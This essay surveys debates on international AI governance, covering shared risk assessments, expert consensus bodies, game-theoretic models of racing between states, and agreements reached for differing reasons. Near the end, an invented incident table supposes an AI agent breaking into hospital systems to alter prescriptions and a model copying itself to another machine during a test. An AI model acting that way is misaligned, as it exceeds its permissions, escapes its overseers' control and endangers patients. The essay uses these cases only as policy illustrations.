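A year earlier, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would help experts agree on the technology's risks and opportunities. Ho and colleagues argued, among other things, that some dangers may require international action before they do any harm, and that governments find it hard to prepare without a widely accepted account of where the technology is heading. They also feared that expert disagreement would get worse as AI's effects multiplied. They thought a commission worthwhile in most circumstances, but doubted that one with broad political representation could build a consensus effectively.

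Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, separates producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about it. Thousands of researchers produce evidence, and the International AI Safety Report synthesises it. Writing before the UN set up its scientific panel, Bommasani found nobody forming a consensus and wanted NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to do so. He makes a weaker claim than Pouget and colleagues do. He thinks consensus would improve policy but concedes that governments have made important policy without consulting scientists.

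The view has supporters in China too. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) puts "insufficient consensus on risk perception" first among the obstacles to coordinated action against the misuse of AI. The writing group came almost entirely from Chinese institutions, but one of the project's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so the two documents are not quite independent evidence of agreement between China and the West. The Chinese report also lists export controls and geopolitical rivalry as obstacles.

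### How experts change what states want

Peter Haas, an American political scientist, developed a theory of how this might happen long before anyone applied it to AI. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal's special issue, pointed out that governments often don't know their own interests on technical problems, though many accounts of international politics assume they do. Few ministers in the 1980s could have worked out for themselves what the ozone layer meant for their country. They had to ask specialists, and the answers affected what they took the national interest to be.

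Haas called such specialists an epistemic community if they formed a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. The members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and practices aimed at solving the problem. Economists as a whole are only a profession, but the followers of one school of economics may be an epistemic community. Haas said that members would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the dispute over whaling, the scientists who studied whales were an epistemic community, but the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners were not.

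The process starts with uncertainty, often after a crisis has disrupted old habits. Leaders can't tell which policy would serve the country, or sometimes which would keep them in office, so they ask experts for advice. The experts offer an interpretation of how the problem works and what each policy would probably do. If they then gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their interpretation becomes routine and may survive later changes in the balance of power. When one network of experts advises several governments, their policies tend to converge.

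Haas wrote that the distribution of power still strongly affects how far states follow experts, and that politics tends to decide when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions. He also warned that a consensus is an accepted belief and may turn out to be wrong. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the idea of epistemic communities had barely developed since 1992 and that most scholars had looked only at groups of scientists. Studies of groups already known for their influence also can't show how often expert groups fail to gain any.

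AI researchers fit the definition only in part. Bommasani mentions some experts who expected AI to displace human labour entirely by 2027 and others who thought it an important but normal technology. These are very different beliefs about causes. But a community may not need perfect unity. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American community behind the idea of nuclear arms control was made up of several factions that had some common ground and shared rivals.

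Many leading AI experts work for the companies whose products they assess. Of the eleven people who proposed the Commission on Frontier AI, five worked for or had contracts with Google DeepMind or OpenAI. That doesn't make them wrong, but when someone's salary depends on staying in a debate, it is hard to tell whether they would leave it if the evidence went against them.

Haas's theory also partly supports Dong's suspicion of "scientific consensus". The expert communities Haas describes share values as well as facts, so a group influential enough to bring governments together will probably introduce some of its own priorities.

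### What a shared assessment could change

Negotiators who disagree about the facts can argue about them for as long as delay suits them. Climate diplomacy has a partial remedy. Once governments have approved the summary of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, they are not supposed to reopen its content in negotiations. An AI equivalent might establish how much a certain kind of model helps someone trying to make a pathogen, and leave delegates to argue about what to do. But better information can also make bargaining harder. Haas noted that experts sometimes help leaders see who would win and who would lose. A government that learns it would lose little has less reason to pay for prevention.

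Governments could also use a shared assessment to learn what the others believe. Two governments may both think untested systems are dangerous and still race, because neither knows that the other thinks so. Suppose a government that sees the danger faces the payoffs of the coordination game, while one that does not see it always races. Suppose also that each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other sees the danger. Even if the other would hold back whenever it sees the danger, holding back is worth only 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, while racing is worth 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so both governments race even when both see the danger.

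A common statement might change the situation here in a way that separate private briefings would not, because each government would know that the other had accepted it. If the statement raised both estimates to 80%, holding back could be worth 2.4, compared with 1.8 for racing. Each side would still have to trust the other to act on what it knew. Officials who spend days arguing over the wording probably reveal more of what their government thinks than a minister who signs a text at a summit.

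Agreed categories are more mundane but probably just as important. The World Internet Conference's report proposes a common grading of AI risks, modelled on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. In March 2011, when Japan was still rating the Fukushima accident at 4, the head of France's nuclear safety authority publicly rated it at 6. Japan later raised its rating to 7. Because both regulators used the same scale, everyone could see that they disagreed and by how much, although the scale did not prevent Japan's low first rating.

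Danger thresholds for AI need similar groundwork. Joe Biden's executive order required developers to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Bommasani reports that some researchers support such thresholds, some consider computing power a poor proxy for risk, and others would use it only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. Estimating the risk itself is also difficult. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act, California's law on frontier AI and the commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul all recommend risk assessments but mostly leave the method open. The EU's code of practice asks for "state of the art" methods, but there is no agreement on what those are.

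Engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system, because people use it in situations its developers never imagined. Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals, one that estimates the risk of particular scenarios and one that sets thresholds with a network of linked probabilities. Two governments that agree to forbid any system with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same system if they use different methods.

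Leaders who accept restraint also need protection at home, where they may lose the support of companies or be accused of helping a rival. Haas observed that if a policy goes badly, leaders can point to the experts' advice and spread the blame. An international assessment should protect them better than a national one, because opponents can't as easily dismiss it as the work of a leader's own advisers. Unfortunately, leaders can also use it to excuse inaction. Haas described some who use expert information to justify waiting, hoping that someone else will be responsible when the trouble comes.

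Finally, officials may learn by taking part. Pouget and colleagues think the work of reaching consensus is politically valuable in itself, because the people who do it go on to shape policy at home and meet again in other negotiations. This is plausible, but they don't test it in their paper, and the officials who volunteer for years of work on a scientific report may already have cared about the subject.

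### Who writes the text and who approves it

The IPCC, which the UN established in 1988, is the usual model. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and institutions. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and ways of limiting it. For one recent assessment, according to Ho and colleagues, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. The authors discuss a question until they agree, rather than voting, and if they can't agree, they state their uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities. "Likely", for example, means at least 66%.

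After several rounds of outside review, delegates from 195 countries must approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the underlying research, so in practice governments can soften or remove a sentence but cannot make the summary contradict that research. The whole cycle takes five to seven years.

By contrast, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the AI report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, had full editorial control. Representatives of thirty countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record a dissent. Ireland's representative dissented, calling the general tone "excessively negative". An interim version of the report was ready in about six months.

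Pouget and colleagues compare these two processes with two others:

| Process | What governments do | Drawback as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC (climate) | Nominate experts and approve the summary line by line | Takes five to seven years and has become more politicised |
| IPBES (biodiversity) | Help choose the questions and approve the summary in less detail | Flexibility has cost it some consistency and relevance to policy |
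| UNSCEAR (atomic radiation) | Supply data and comment on drafts, without approving them | Suits a stable science and avoids the technology's economic benefits |
| Bletchley report (advanced AI) | Comment on drafts and may record dissent | Involved a few dozen mostly rich countries and covered only risks from general-purpose AI |

They concluded that no single process could meet every need. Involving more governments makes a report more legitimate but slower to produce. Peer review protects its quality but excludes the newest data, much of which companies keep to themselves. They therefore wanted two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, and governments would approve it much as they approve the IPCC's summaries. Independent scientists would publish a narrower one on the most advanced systems at least once a year, and governments would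 do little more than endorse the questions it addresses.

The two teams would share advisers and hold joint events, but neither report would have to wait for the other. Pouget and colleagues preferred to keep the scientists' report outside the UN so that a diplomatic quarrel could not delay or weaken it. They considered having it hosted by the network of government AI safety institutes, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) or the International Science Council. Each had a serious weakness. The OECD, for instance, has long produced annual technical reports, but many countries regard it as a club of rich nations, and China could hardly have taken part as an equal.

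The UN did not follow this advice. The panel it created in 2025 reports every year, and its members write the text themselves. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a brief from the United Nations University, likens the panel to the IPCC because both inform governments without prescribing policy. Unlike the IPCC, however, the panel does not submit its text to governments for line-by-line approval. Bengio co-chairs the panel and has also chaired the International AI Safety Report. Governments now have two assessments led by scientists, but none that they have approved line by line. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN could waste the legitimacy that comes from involving every member state.

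### Caution, delay and the choice of topics

Governments may water down the findings when they approve a report line by line. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Even without pressure from governments, a search for consensus can sideline extreme possibilities, as Bommasani concedes, because scientists agree most easily on expected outcomes that they can estimate numerically.

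The IPCC's 2007 assessment is a well-known example. It projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but the range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors thought the published science was too weak to support a number. They stated this omission in the report, but a minister who remembered only the range would have missed the worst possibility.

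This is particularly worrying for AI, because experts disagree most about its extreme risks. Excluding governments from the drafting would not solve the problem. It would probably help more to require authors to describe the worst plausible outcomes and explain how they disagree about them, even where they can't attach a probability.

An AI assessment produced at the IPCC's pace would also be obsolete before it appeared. Even at the slower of the rates the UN panel reported, a doubling every seven months, agents' capacity for software tasks would grow by a factor of about 380 in five years. An annual report would reduce this problem but not remove it, and faster drafting would not give assessors access to data that companies keep private. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect test results and usage figures from companies and anonymize them before passing them on.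 Ho and colleagues thought rapid change might call for nimbler panels with less political authority, but leaders would then find it harder to justify their decisions at home by citing a panel's findings.

The choice of topics is harder to fix. Limiting a report to the most advanced systems implies that their risks matter most, which may frustrate poorer countries and also, Pouget and colleagues suggest, powers such as China and France that want to build up their own AI industries. A report that covers everything gives states more to disagree about, and Britain or the United States may complain that it dilutes the discussion of risk. Agreeing on evidence therefore always involves some agreement on priorities, because someone has to decide which evidence to collect. At IPBES, governments help set the questions before the scientists start work, so they at least have that argument openly.

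Bommasani also warns that parallel efforts, though useful in most research, can fragment a consensus. If two bodies answered the same question differently, each government could cite the answer it preferred. Pouget and colleagues worry instead that pressure to align the two reports would compromise the independent one. Both concerns are reasonable. The risk of fragmentation seems acceptable when reports cover different subjects, but both existing reports cover the risks of advanced AI.

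Some researchers doubt that there is any consensus to be found. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. He gives the example of open models, where experts dispute the level of danger but now broadly agree that the right question is how much danger the models add to what people could already do without them. This agreement does not show whether AI assessments have got much further.

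### A precondition or a help?

The strong version of the claim, that every kind of coordination needs a shared assessment of risk, is difficult to defend. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, without a joint scientific assessment, that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The World Internet Conference's report cites this agreement as progress. Both men surely understood the danger already, and a defender could reply that this was a shared understanding. But if any unspoken common belief counts, the claim gives governments no reason to set up panels and write reports.

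Cooperation can also come before shared understanding. In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), Haas studied a joint plan to protect the Mediterranean from pollution. He found that after governments had agreed to cooperate, the plan empowered a group of experts who persuaded them to pursue new objectives, and national policies converged as a result.

Pouget and colleagues support their claim with three fields that have an assessment body and have made some progress. These cases can't show that the assessment was necessary. Testing that would require looking for agreements that states reached without an assessment, and earlier treaties are the best place to look.

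These objections don't refute the weaker claim that a shared assessment helps, but a government can't use that claim to decide how long to wait for one. The right wait probably depends on the measure. A hotline for reporting accidents requires little more than a shared belief that accidents can happen, but a rule that halts a model's training at a danger threshold won't work unless the parties measure the danger in compatible ways. Agreement on evidence also matters more when a measure is expensive and the harm has not yet happened, because a government then has little besides forecasts to persuade its own public or a rival.

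## The case that rival interests, not rival beliefs, are the obstacle

A government may persuade its rival that AI is dangerous, but the rival may still race to develop it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that attempts to govern AI internationally have failed because of the technology's political economy (roughly, who profits from it and who has the power to restrain them), not "a lack of foresight". If they are right, Dong and the advocates of a shared assessment both give too much weight to what governments believe.

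The argument depends on distinguishing conflicts of belief from conflicts of interest. A conflict of belief would end if the parties accepted the same facts, but a conflict of interest would continue because one party would still gain from something that harms the other. Two governments that disagree about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen have a conflict of belief, which a good test might end. If they agree that it can, but one of them earns a great deal from selling the model abroad, testing will not resolve their conflict of interest.

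### Four barriers

Wilkinson and colleagues start with rivalry between the United States and China. They argue that the United States has no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate the industry at home. This overlooks the main benefit a treaty could offer Washington, which is restraint by Chinese developers. China, for its part, cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Many other countries depend on one of the two for technology and care more about access to it than about strict rules.

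International institutions are too weak to change these incentives. The UN cannot overrule its members on technology, and because it works by consensus, its texts tend towards whatever the least willing member will sign. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) made a similar diagnosis two years earlier in *Global AI governance*, treating rivalry, dysfunctional institutions and disagreement over priorities as separate problems. They also noted that so few places can develop advanced AI that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. The number of governments that would have to agree is therefore probably not the main difficulty.

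Companies are another barrier. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, whereas the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Regulators often have to rely on what developers tell them. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, think this barrier matters more than any division between East and West, because every government is struggling with technology that private companies developed with little public oversight. If they are right, talking about "the interest" of a state may be misleading, since a company may get most of the gain from racing while the public bears most of the danger.

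The remaining barrier is disagreement over facts, which fits badly with the others. Trust in science and the media has declined, companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, and governments increasingly disagree about what counts as evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that international agreements "cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk". This is close to the position of Pouget and colleagues, and if it is true, beliefs are an obstacle after all.

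Wilkinson and colleagues don't explain how the two claims fit together. They could say that governments need both agreed facts and a reason to act on them. That would be consistent but probably too strong, since Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons without a joint assessment. A more useful answer is that whether agreed facts change what governments do depends on how much each side gains by racing.

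### An illustrative example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states can each race to build a more powerful AI system or hold back. A state that races gains 15, whatever the other does. Each state that races also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which both states would lose 200. It therefore creates an expected loss of 0.05 × 200 = 10 for itself and another 10 for its rival.

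| What the states do | Result for state A | Result for state B |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only A races | 15 − 10 = 5 | −10 |
| Only B races | −10 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Both race | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 − 20 = −5 |

Both states accept every number in the table, so their beliefs don't conflict. Each still does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −5 instead of −10 if the other races. Both therefore race and end at −5 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a scientific panel that confirmed the figure of 5 points would not change either state's choice. Real leaders may do better, as people in laboratory versions of the game often do.

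Now suppose both states put the added chance at 8 percentage points. A state that races then has an expected loss of 16, which is more than the 15 it gains, so both hold back even without a treaty. Racing is worthwhile only if a state puts the added chance below 15/200, or 7.5 percentage points.

If A believes 5 and B believes 8, only A races. A shared assessment could make the outcome better or worse. If scientists settle on 8, A stops racing. If they settle on 5, and 5 is correct, B starts racing too, the combined result falls from −5 to −10, and a catastrophe becomes more likely even though both states now agree on the truth.

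Racing can harm the two states together even when it benefits the one that races. A racer gains 15 but exposes the pair to a combined loss of 400, so racing does more harm than good once it adds more than 15/400, or 3.75 percentage points, to the risk of that loss. Between 3.75 and 7.5 points, each state still benefits from racing, so agreement on the facts cannot end their conflict of interest. They would need a treaty with verification and penalties, or some other way of changing what each gains. Above 7.5 points, racing is a net loss for the racer too, so the states only need to believe the evidence.

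Beliefs therefore matter when they are near the line or on opposite sides of it. Two governments whose estimates are 1 and 3 points, or 10 and 30, disagree a great deal, but their disagreement doesn't affect whether they race.

A company may accept a different level of added risk. If it collects the whole gain of 15 but can lose no more than its own value, say 50, it will want to race until doing so adds 30 percentage points to the chance of disaster. A government that adopts such a company's view of the national interest will keep racing at risks well above those its citizens would accept.

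### Whether a greater danger stops the race

Researchers have built more detailed versions of this game, and they disagree about how much the size of the danger matters. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two countries competing to develop AGI, AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. Both countries have the same information and perceive the same risks, yet they tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater than the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Beliefs still matter in this account, because Abraham and colleagues expect the race to continue until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the dangers.

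*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to expect a severe conflict of interest. Its formula for a state's security is the state's own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure if its rival continues. Defeat by a rival is also an immediate risk, whereas the dangers of badly controlled AI are in the future. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, which makes this pessimistic result fairly easy to reach.

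Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, includes the catastrophe and finds that its size makes no difference. Suppose the state that deploys AGI first pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize *V*, while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise both states lose *D*. The expected payoffs are:

- for the leader, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
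- for the follower, −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever π*V* is greater than *I*. Doubling *D* therefore gives neither state a reason to wait.

This result assumes that somebody will deploy the system anyway, so Tan's follower faces the same chance of catastrophe as the leader. The two-state example does not make this assumption, and a state that holds back there removes its own 5 points from the danger. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each side should expect the other to keep accelerating. That may be true, but it is a belief about the rival, and a government could be wrong about it.

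Beliefs also affect the race through what Tan calls the "saviour premium". A state that thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If *D* is 200 and the difference is 5 percentage points, the premium is 10. Each rival may believe its own system is safer, though at least one of them must be wrong. In that case, complete agreement about how terrible a catastrophe would be could make them race harder.

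Other researchers think a great enough danger changes states' incentives. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise suggests that accumulating risks, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

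Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, provide formulas for when a state would pause rather than race. They assume that a state which wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If two states are equally advanced, the prize is winner-takes-all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas imply that a state will answer a pause with a pause once it values the loss from catastrophe at about 1.6 times the gain from a safe victory. It will pause while its rival races only if it values the loss at about 8.9 times that gain. Between those values, both states would pause if each trusted the other to do so.

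Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards restraint, but much of their evidence consists of opinion polls, open letters and official actions from 2023 and 2024, including the Biden order that Trump rescinded. They also assume that both states see the same cost and leave differing beliefs to future work.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar middle range in a model of two companies, which they think might also apply to the United States and China. The companies face a growing risk of disaster as their capabilities outpace safety research. Among the strategies the paper compares, only racing can last when the risk is low, and only restraint, in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up, can last when it is high. At intermediate levels, either can last. Restraint is harder to sustain if each company can hide its newest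 systems for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

In this middle range, the outcome depends on what each side believes the other will do. A scientific report on AI's dangers can't settle that, although verification might. Fudenberg and Koh mention that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and that the heads of several competing companies soon supported the idea. Each company could still reason that if it slowed down, a rival would press ahead.

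Yoshua Bengio has said that international agreement is now in every country's rational interest, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. He may be right. In the two-state example, too, an agreement to hold back is in both states' interest, even when each adds only 5 points, but each also has an interest in breaking it.

### Interests that rest on estimates

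Haas would object that governments often learn what their interests are from experts, so interests consist partly of beliefs. In the example, the gain of 15 is an estimate, like the 5 points of added danger. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world for decades will put the gain much higher than one that expects its rivals to catch up within six months. If the gain is only 8, the dividing line falls to 4 points, and two states that believe the added danger is 5 points will hold back. Estimates of what winning is worth could therefore matter as much as estimates of the danger.

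Roberts and colleagues partly support this objection. They argue that seeing AI as central to national advantage, and talking of an "arms race", has damaged trust and made cooperation harder. Some industry figures have used such talk to ask for more public funding and less regulation.

A defender of the interests view could reply that those industry figures will still want the money after a panel has corrected their claims. Leaders who gain from racing also have a motive to believe that the added danger is 5 points when the evidence supports 8. Even perfect estimates would leave a conflict if the added danger were between 3.75 and 7.5 points.

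The reply is persuasive about companies, because many of their gains are near-term and easy to measure. An export ban costs a chipmaker sales this year, whatever anyone believes about superintelligence. The reply is less persuasive about governments, because the lasting dominance over rivals that is supposed to motivate them is itself a forecast, and it isn't obviously better supported than the forecasts of catastrophe.

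### What a crisis can change

Wilkinson and colleagues think governments may not make rapid progress until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. A crisis can also shorten the time for objections and weaken the people who normally block agreement. The researchers don't want a crisis, and they call preparing for one "explicitly second-best" to agreement in advance. The United States and China have since opened talks on AI without waiting for a catastrophe, but these fall far short of the binding rules that Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind.

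Wilkinson and colleagues' most encouraging case is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Central banks and finance ministries coordinated emergency lending and bank rescues, and the G20 became the main forum for global economic policy. Governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers to the financial system, and regulators agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this success to harm that affected all the major economies alike, a cause that experts understood, institutions that already existed, and officials with the authority to act quickly. Poorer countries suffered too but had little say in the new rules.

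The 2008 financial crisis harmed countries less evenly than is sometimes claimed. China's economy grew by more than 9% in 2009, yet China adopted Basel III. Equal harm may help governments agree, but perhaps they can also agree when the harm is less equal.

WannaCry led to more modest changes. In May 2017 this program, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks. Internationally, the attack helped clarify that hospitals should be off limits, but governments created little that was new, because no institution had the authority or a prepared plan.

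COVID-19 was by far the deadliest of the three crises, but it produced few lasting international arrangements. Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of between 19.2 and 36.3 million excess deaths. Governments disputed the origin of the virus, politicised expert advice and competed for vaccines, while the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is least likely to improve governance when people contest its origins, or when governments can blame someone else instead of admitting a shared weakness.

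Three cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, especially as Wilkinson and colleagues chose them for their variety. But they show how much the argument about crises depends on beliefs. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which Wilkinson and colleagues credit with bringing about international rules on nuclear safety, changed what leaders and voters believed about reactors elsewhere without making those reactors more dangerous. That made it politically harder to do nothing. If an AI crisis moved both states in the example from 5 points to 8, it would work the same way as a successful scientific report but do much more harm.

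### When governments misread a crisis

An AI crisis may be unusually easy to misread. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a country's electricity grid. Investigators might need weeks to find out whether the cause was a rival government, a criminal group or a system that nobody controlled, and many people would not believe the answer. A government that blamed its rival might decide it needed more powerful AI to defend itself. In the numerical example, if such fears raised each state's gain from racing from 15 to 20 points, the dividing line would move to 10 points. Both states could learn from the crisis that the danger was 8 points and still race, ending at −12 each.

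Tan expects that even a disaster the rivals understood correctly would not deter them from racing, because the winner would still take everything. Tan would rather change the payoffs directly, by making developers post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy a system without a safety certificate, or by guaranteeing the loser a share of the gains. Tan admits that full deterrence would require impossibly large sums. The rivals would also have to agree on who issues the certificates.

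Wilkinson and colleagues accept that governments may misread a crisis, and recommend preparing for one with joint investigations, emergency lines between officials, procedures for shutting models down and draft treaties. This partly answers Chesterman and Hall, who write that if governments wait for a crisis before building serious institutions, "we will already have failed". But these preparations require some of the cooperation that rivalry is supposed to prevent. The United States and China could hardly investigate an incident together without first agreeing on who may examine the computers involved. Drafting a treaty in advance may be easier, because governments can settle its main obligations and leave the most contentious questions about AI for later.

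## The case for agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Lawyers often postpone contentious questions so that they can settle practical ones. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the result an incompletely theorised agreement, in which parties support the same measure for different reasons. If governments can reach such agreements on AI, they may not need the shared assessment that Pouget and colleagues call a precondition, and they could keep their separate risk narratives, as Dong recommends.

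### How people agree without a theory

Judges who disagree about liberty or equality still have to decide cases together, under time pressure, and go on working with one another. Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that they manage this by agreeing on the result and on a modest explanation for it, and leaving the deeper questions alone. He observes that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. People who want to protect endangered species, for example, may believe that humans have duties to nature, that ecosystems need the species, or that an obscure plant may one day provide a medicine, but they can all support the same law.

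Diplomats often do the reverse, agreeing on an abstraction and leaving the particulars open, which Sunstein treats as a different kind of agreement. Legislators do this when they tell an agency to provide "a margin of safety" and leave others to decide what that means. Governments' agreements on AI were mostly of this abstract kind when the UN met in Geneva in July 2026. Shortly before the meeting, Katy Knight, the head of an American foundation, wrote in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* that there was growing agreement on what AI's challenges are but very little on how to address them.

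Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy, though to disagreements among researchers rather than states. Some researchers worry mainly about present harms and others about future systems, a division Bristow and colleagues also describe. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups set aside their disagreement when nobody is likely to resolve it soon and they share an urgent practical problem. They suggested several policies that both groups could support, including limits on military AI and measures against AI-generated disinformation. The first group would support the disinformation measures to protect public debate now, and the second because a misinformed society would cope badly with more powerful systems.

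States are often rivals in a way that these researchers are not, so the idea may not work for states. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought governments could make progress on AI without resolving philosophical questions or decades of political tension, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. They argued that mistrust and misunderstanding were often bigger barriers than different ethical principles. If so, a text that avoids philosophical questions would still leave the bigger barrier of mistrust in place.

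### Agreements that survive a shift in power

The American philosopher John Rawls set a more demanding standard. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he asked how a democracy could stay stable when its citizens hold incompatible religions and philosophies. In an overlapping consensus, citizens all support the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons from their own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the example of religious freedom, which the Second Vatican Council endorsed on Catholic grounds and an atheist could endorse for different reasons.

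Sunstein is mostly interested in people who disagree on principles but agree on a particular case, whereas Rawls is more interested in agreement on the principles themselves. Rawls also requires the agreement to last if one group becomes dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed this test, because both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy. They might have tolerated each other while neither could win, but Rawls called that a mere *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that depends on the balance of power. His typical example was a treaty between two states with opposed interests, which each state keeps only as long as it has nothing to gain by breaking it.

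Most agreements on AI between the United States and China would probably be of this kind. Rawls was looking for the basis of a just society, but a treaty that lasted twenty years because it suited both sides would be a success by most diplomatic standards. His test is still useful to negotiators, who can ask which party would stop complying if it became much stronger.

### One reporting rule, three motives

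Suppose three states are negotiating a rule on reporting AI incidents. State A fears losing control of AI systems, state B worries about cyberattacks, and state C wants to protect consumers. They have some existing law to draw on. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), notes that California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", that New York sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and that Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting. The three states could probably all sign something like this:

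> A developer shall notify its national authority within 72 hours of learning that one of its AI systems has taken an unauthorised action that caused serious harm. The developer shall report the time of the incident, the sector affected, the likely cause and the steps taken to contain it. The authority shall inform the other parties within a further 24 hours.

The report's contents closely resemble a template that Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, proposes for China and the United States in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). His template also includes how confident the sender is about who was responsible, and any signs of faked evidence. He wants officials to use the channel to find out whether an anomaly is real and spreading, and to leave blame for later.

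The draft gives no reason for reporting incidents, so State A can treat the reports as early warnings of systems escaping control, State B as intelligence about new attacks, and State C as a register of dangerous products. Their reasons matter once they have to decide which incidents must be reported.

| Invented incident | A (loss of control) | B (cybersecurity) | C (consumer protection) |
|---|---|---|---|
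| An AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and alters prescriptions | Report | Report | Report |
| During a closed test, a model copies itself to another machine before staff stop it | Report | Perhaps | No need |
| Thieves steal a model's weights but have not used them | Report | Report | No need |
| A chatbot tells thousands of people to take the wrong dose of a medicine | No need | No need | Report |

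The draft clearly covers the hospital case. It leaves out the closed test and the theft because neither has caused serious harm yet. A, B and C would sincerely disagree about whether its wording covers the chatbot. C would say that nobody authorised the chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, while A and B would say that it gave a bad answer but took no unauthorised action.

They could avoid this by listing all four kinds of incident, so that each state gets the reports it wants. But this would be more a trade than an incompletely theorised agreement, because each state would accept some duties it saw no point in. C's regulator, for instance, would have little reason to pursue a developer over a closed test that harmed nobody.

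The states would also disagree about what to do with a report. C would want to name the product so that people could avoid it. B would want to keep the report secret until engineers had fixed the flaw, and A might want to give independent researchers technical details that B feared attackers would use. If the incident was serious enough, A might want the developer to stop training the model, while B wanted only a repair and C wanted compensation for the victims.

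The rule might not pass Rawls's test either. If B built defences so good that it learned little from foreign reports, it would have less reason to send its own. A would probably keep reporting even if it took the lead in AI, because the most advanced country has at least as much reason as others to fear losing control of its systems.

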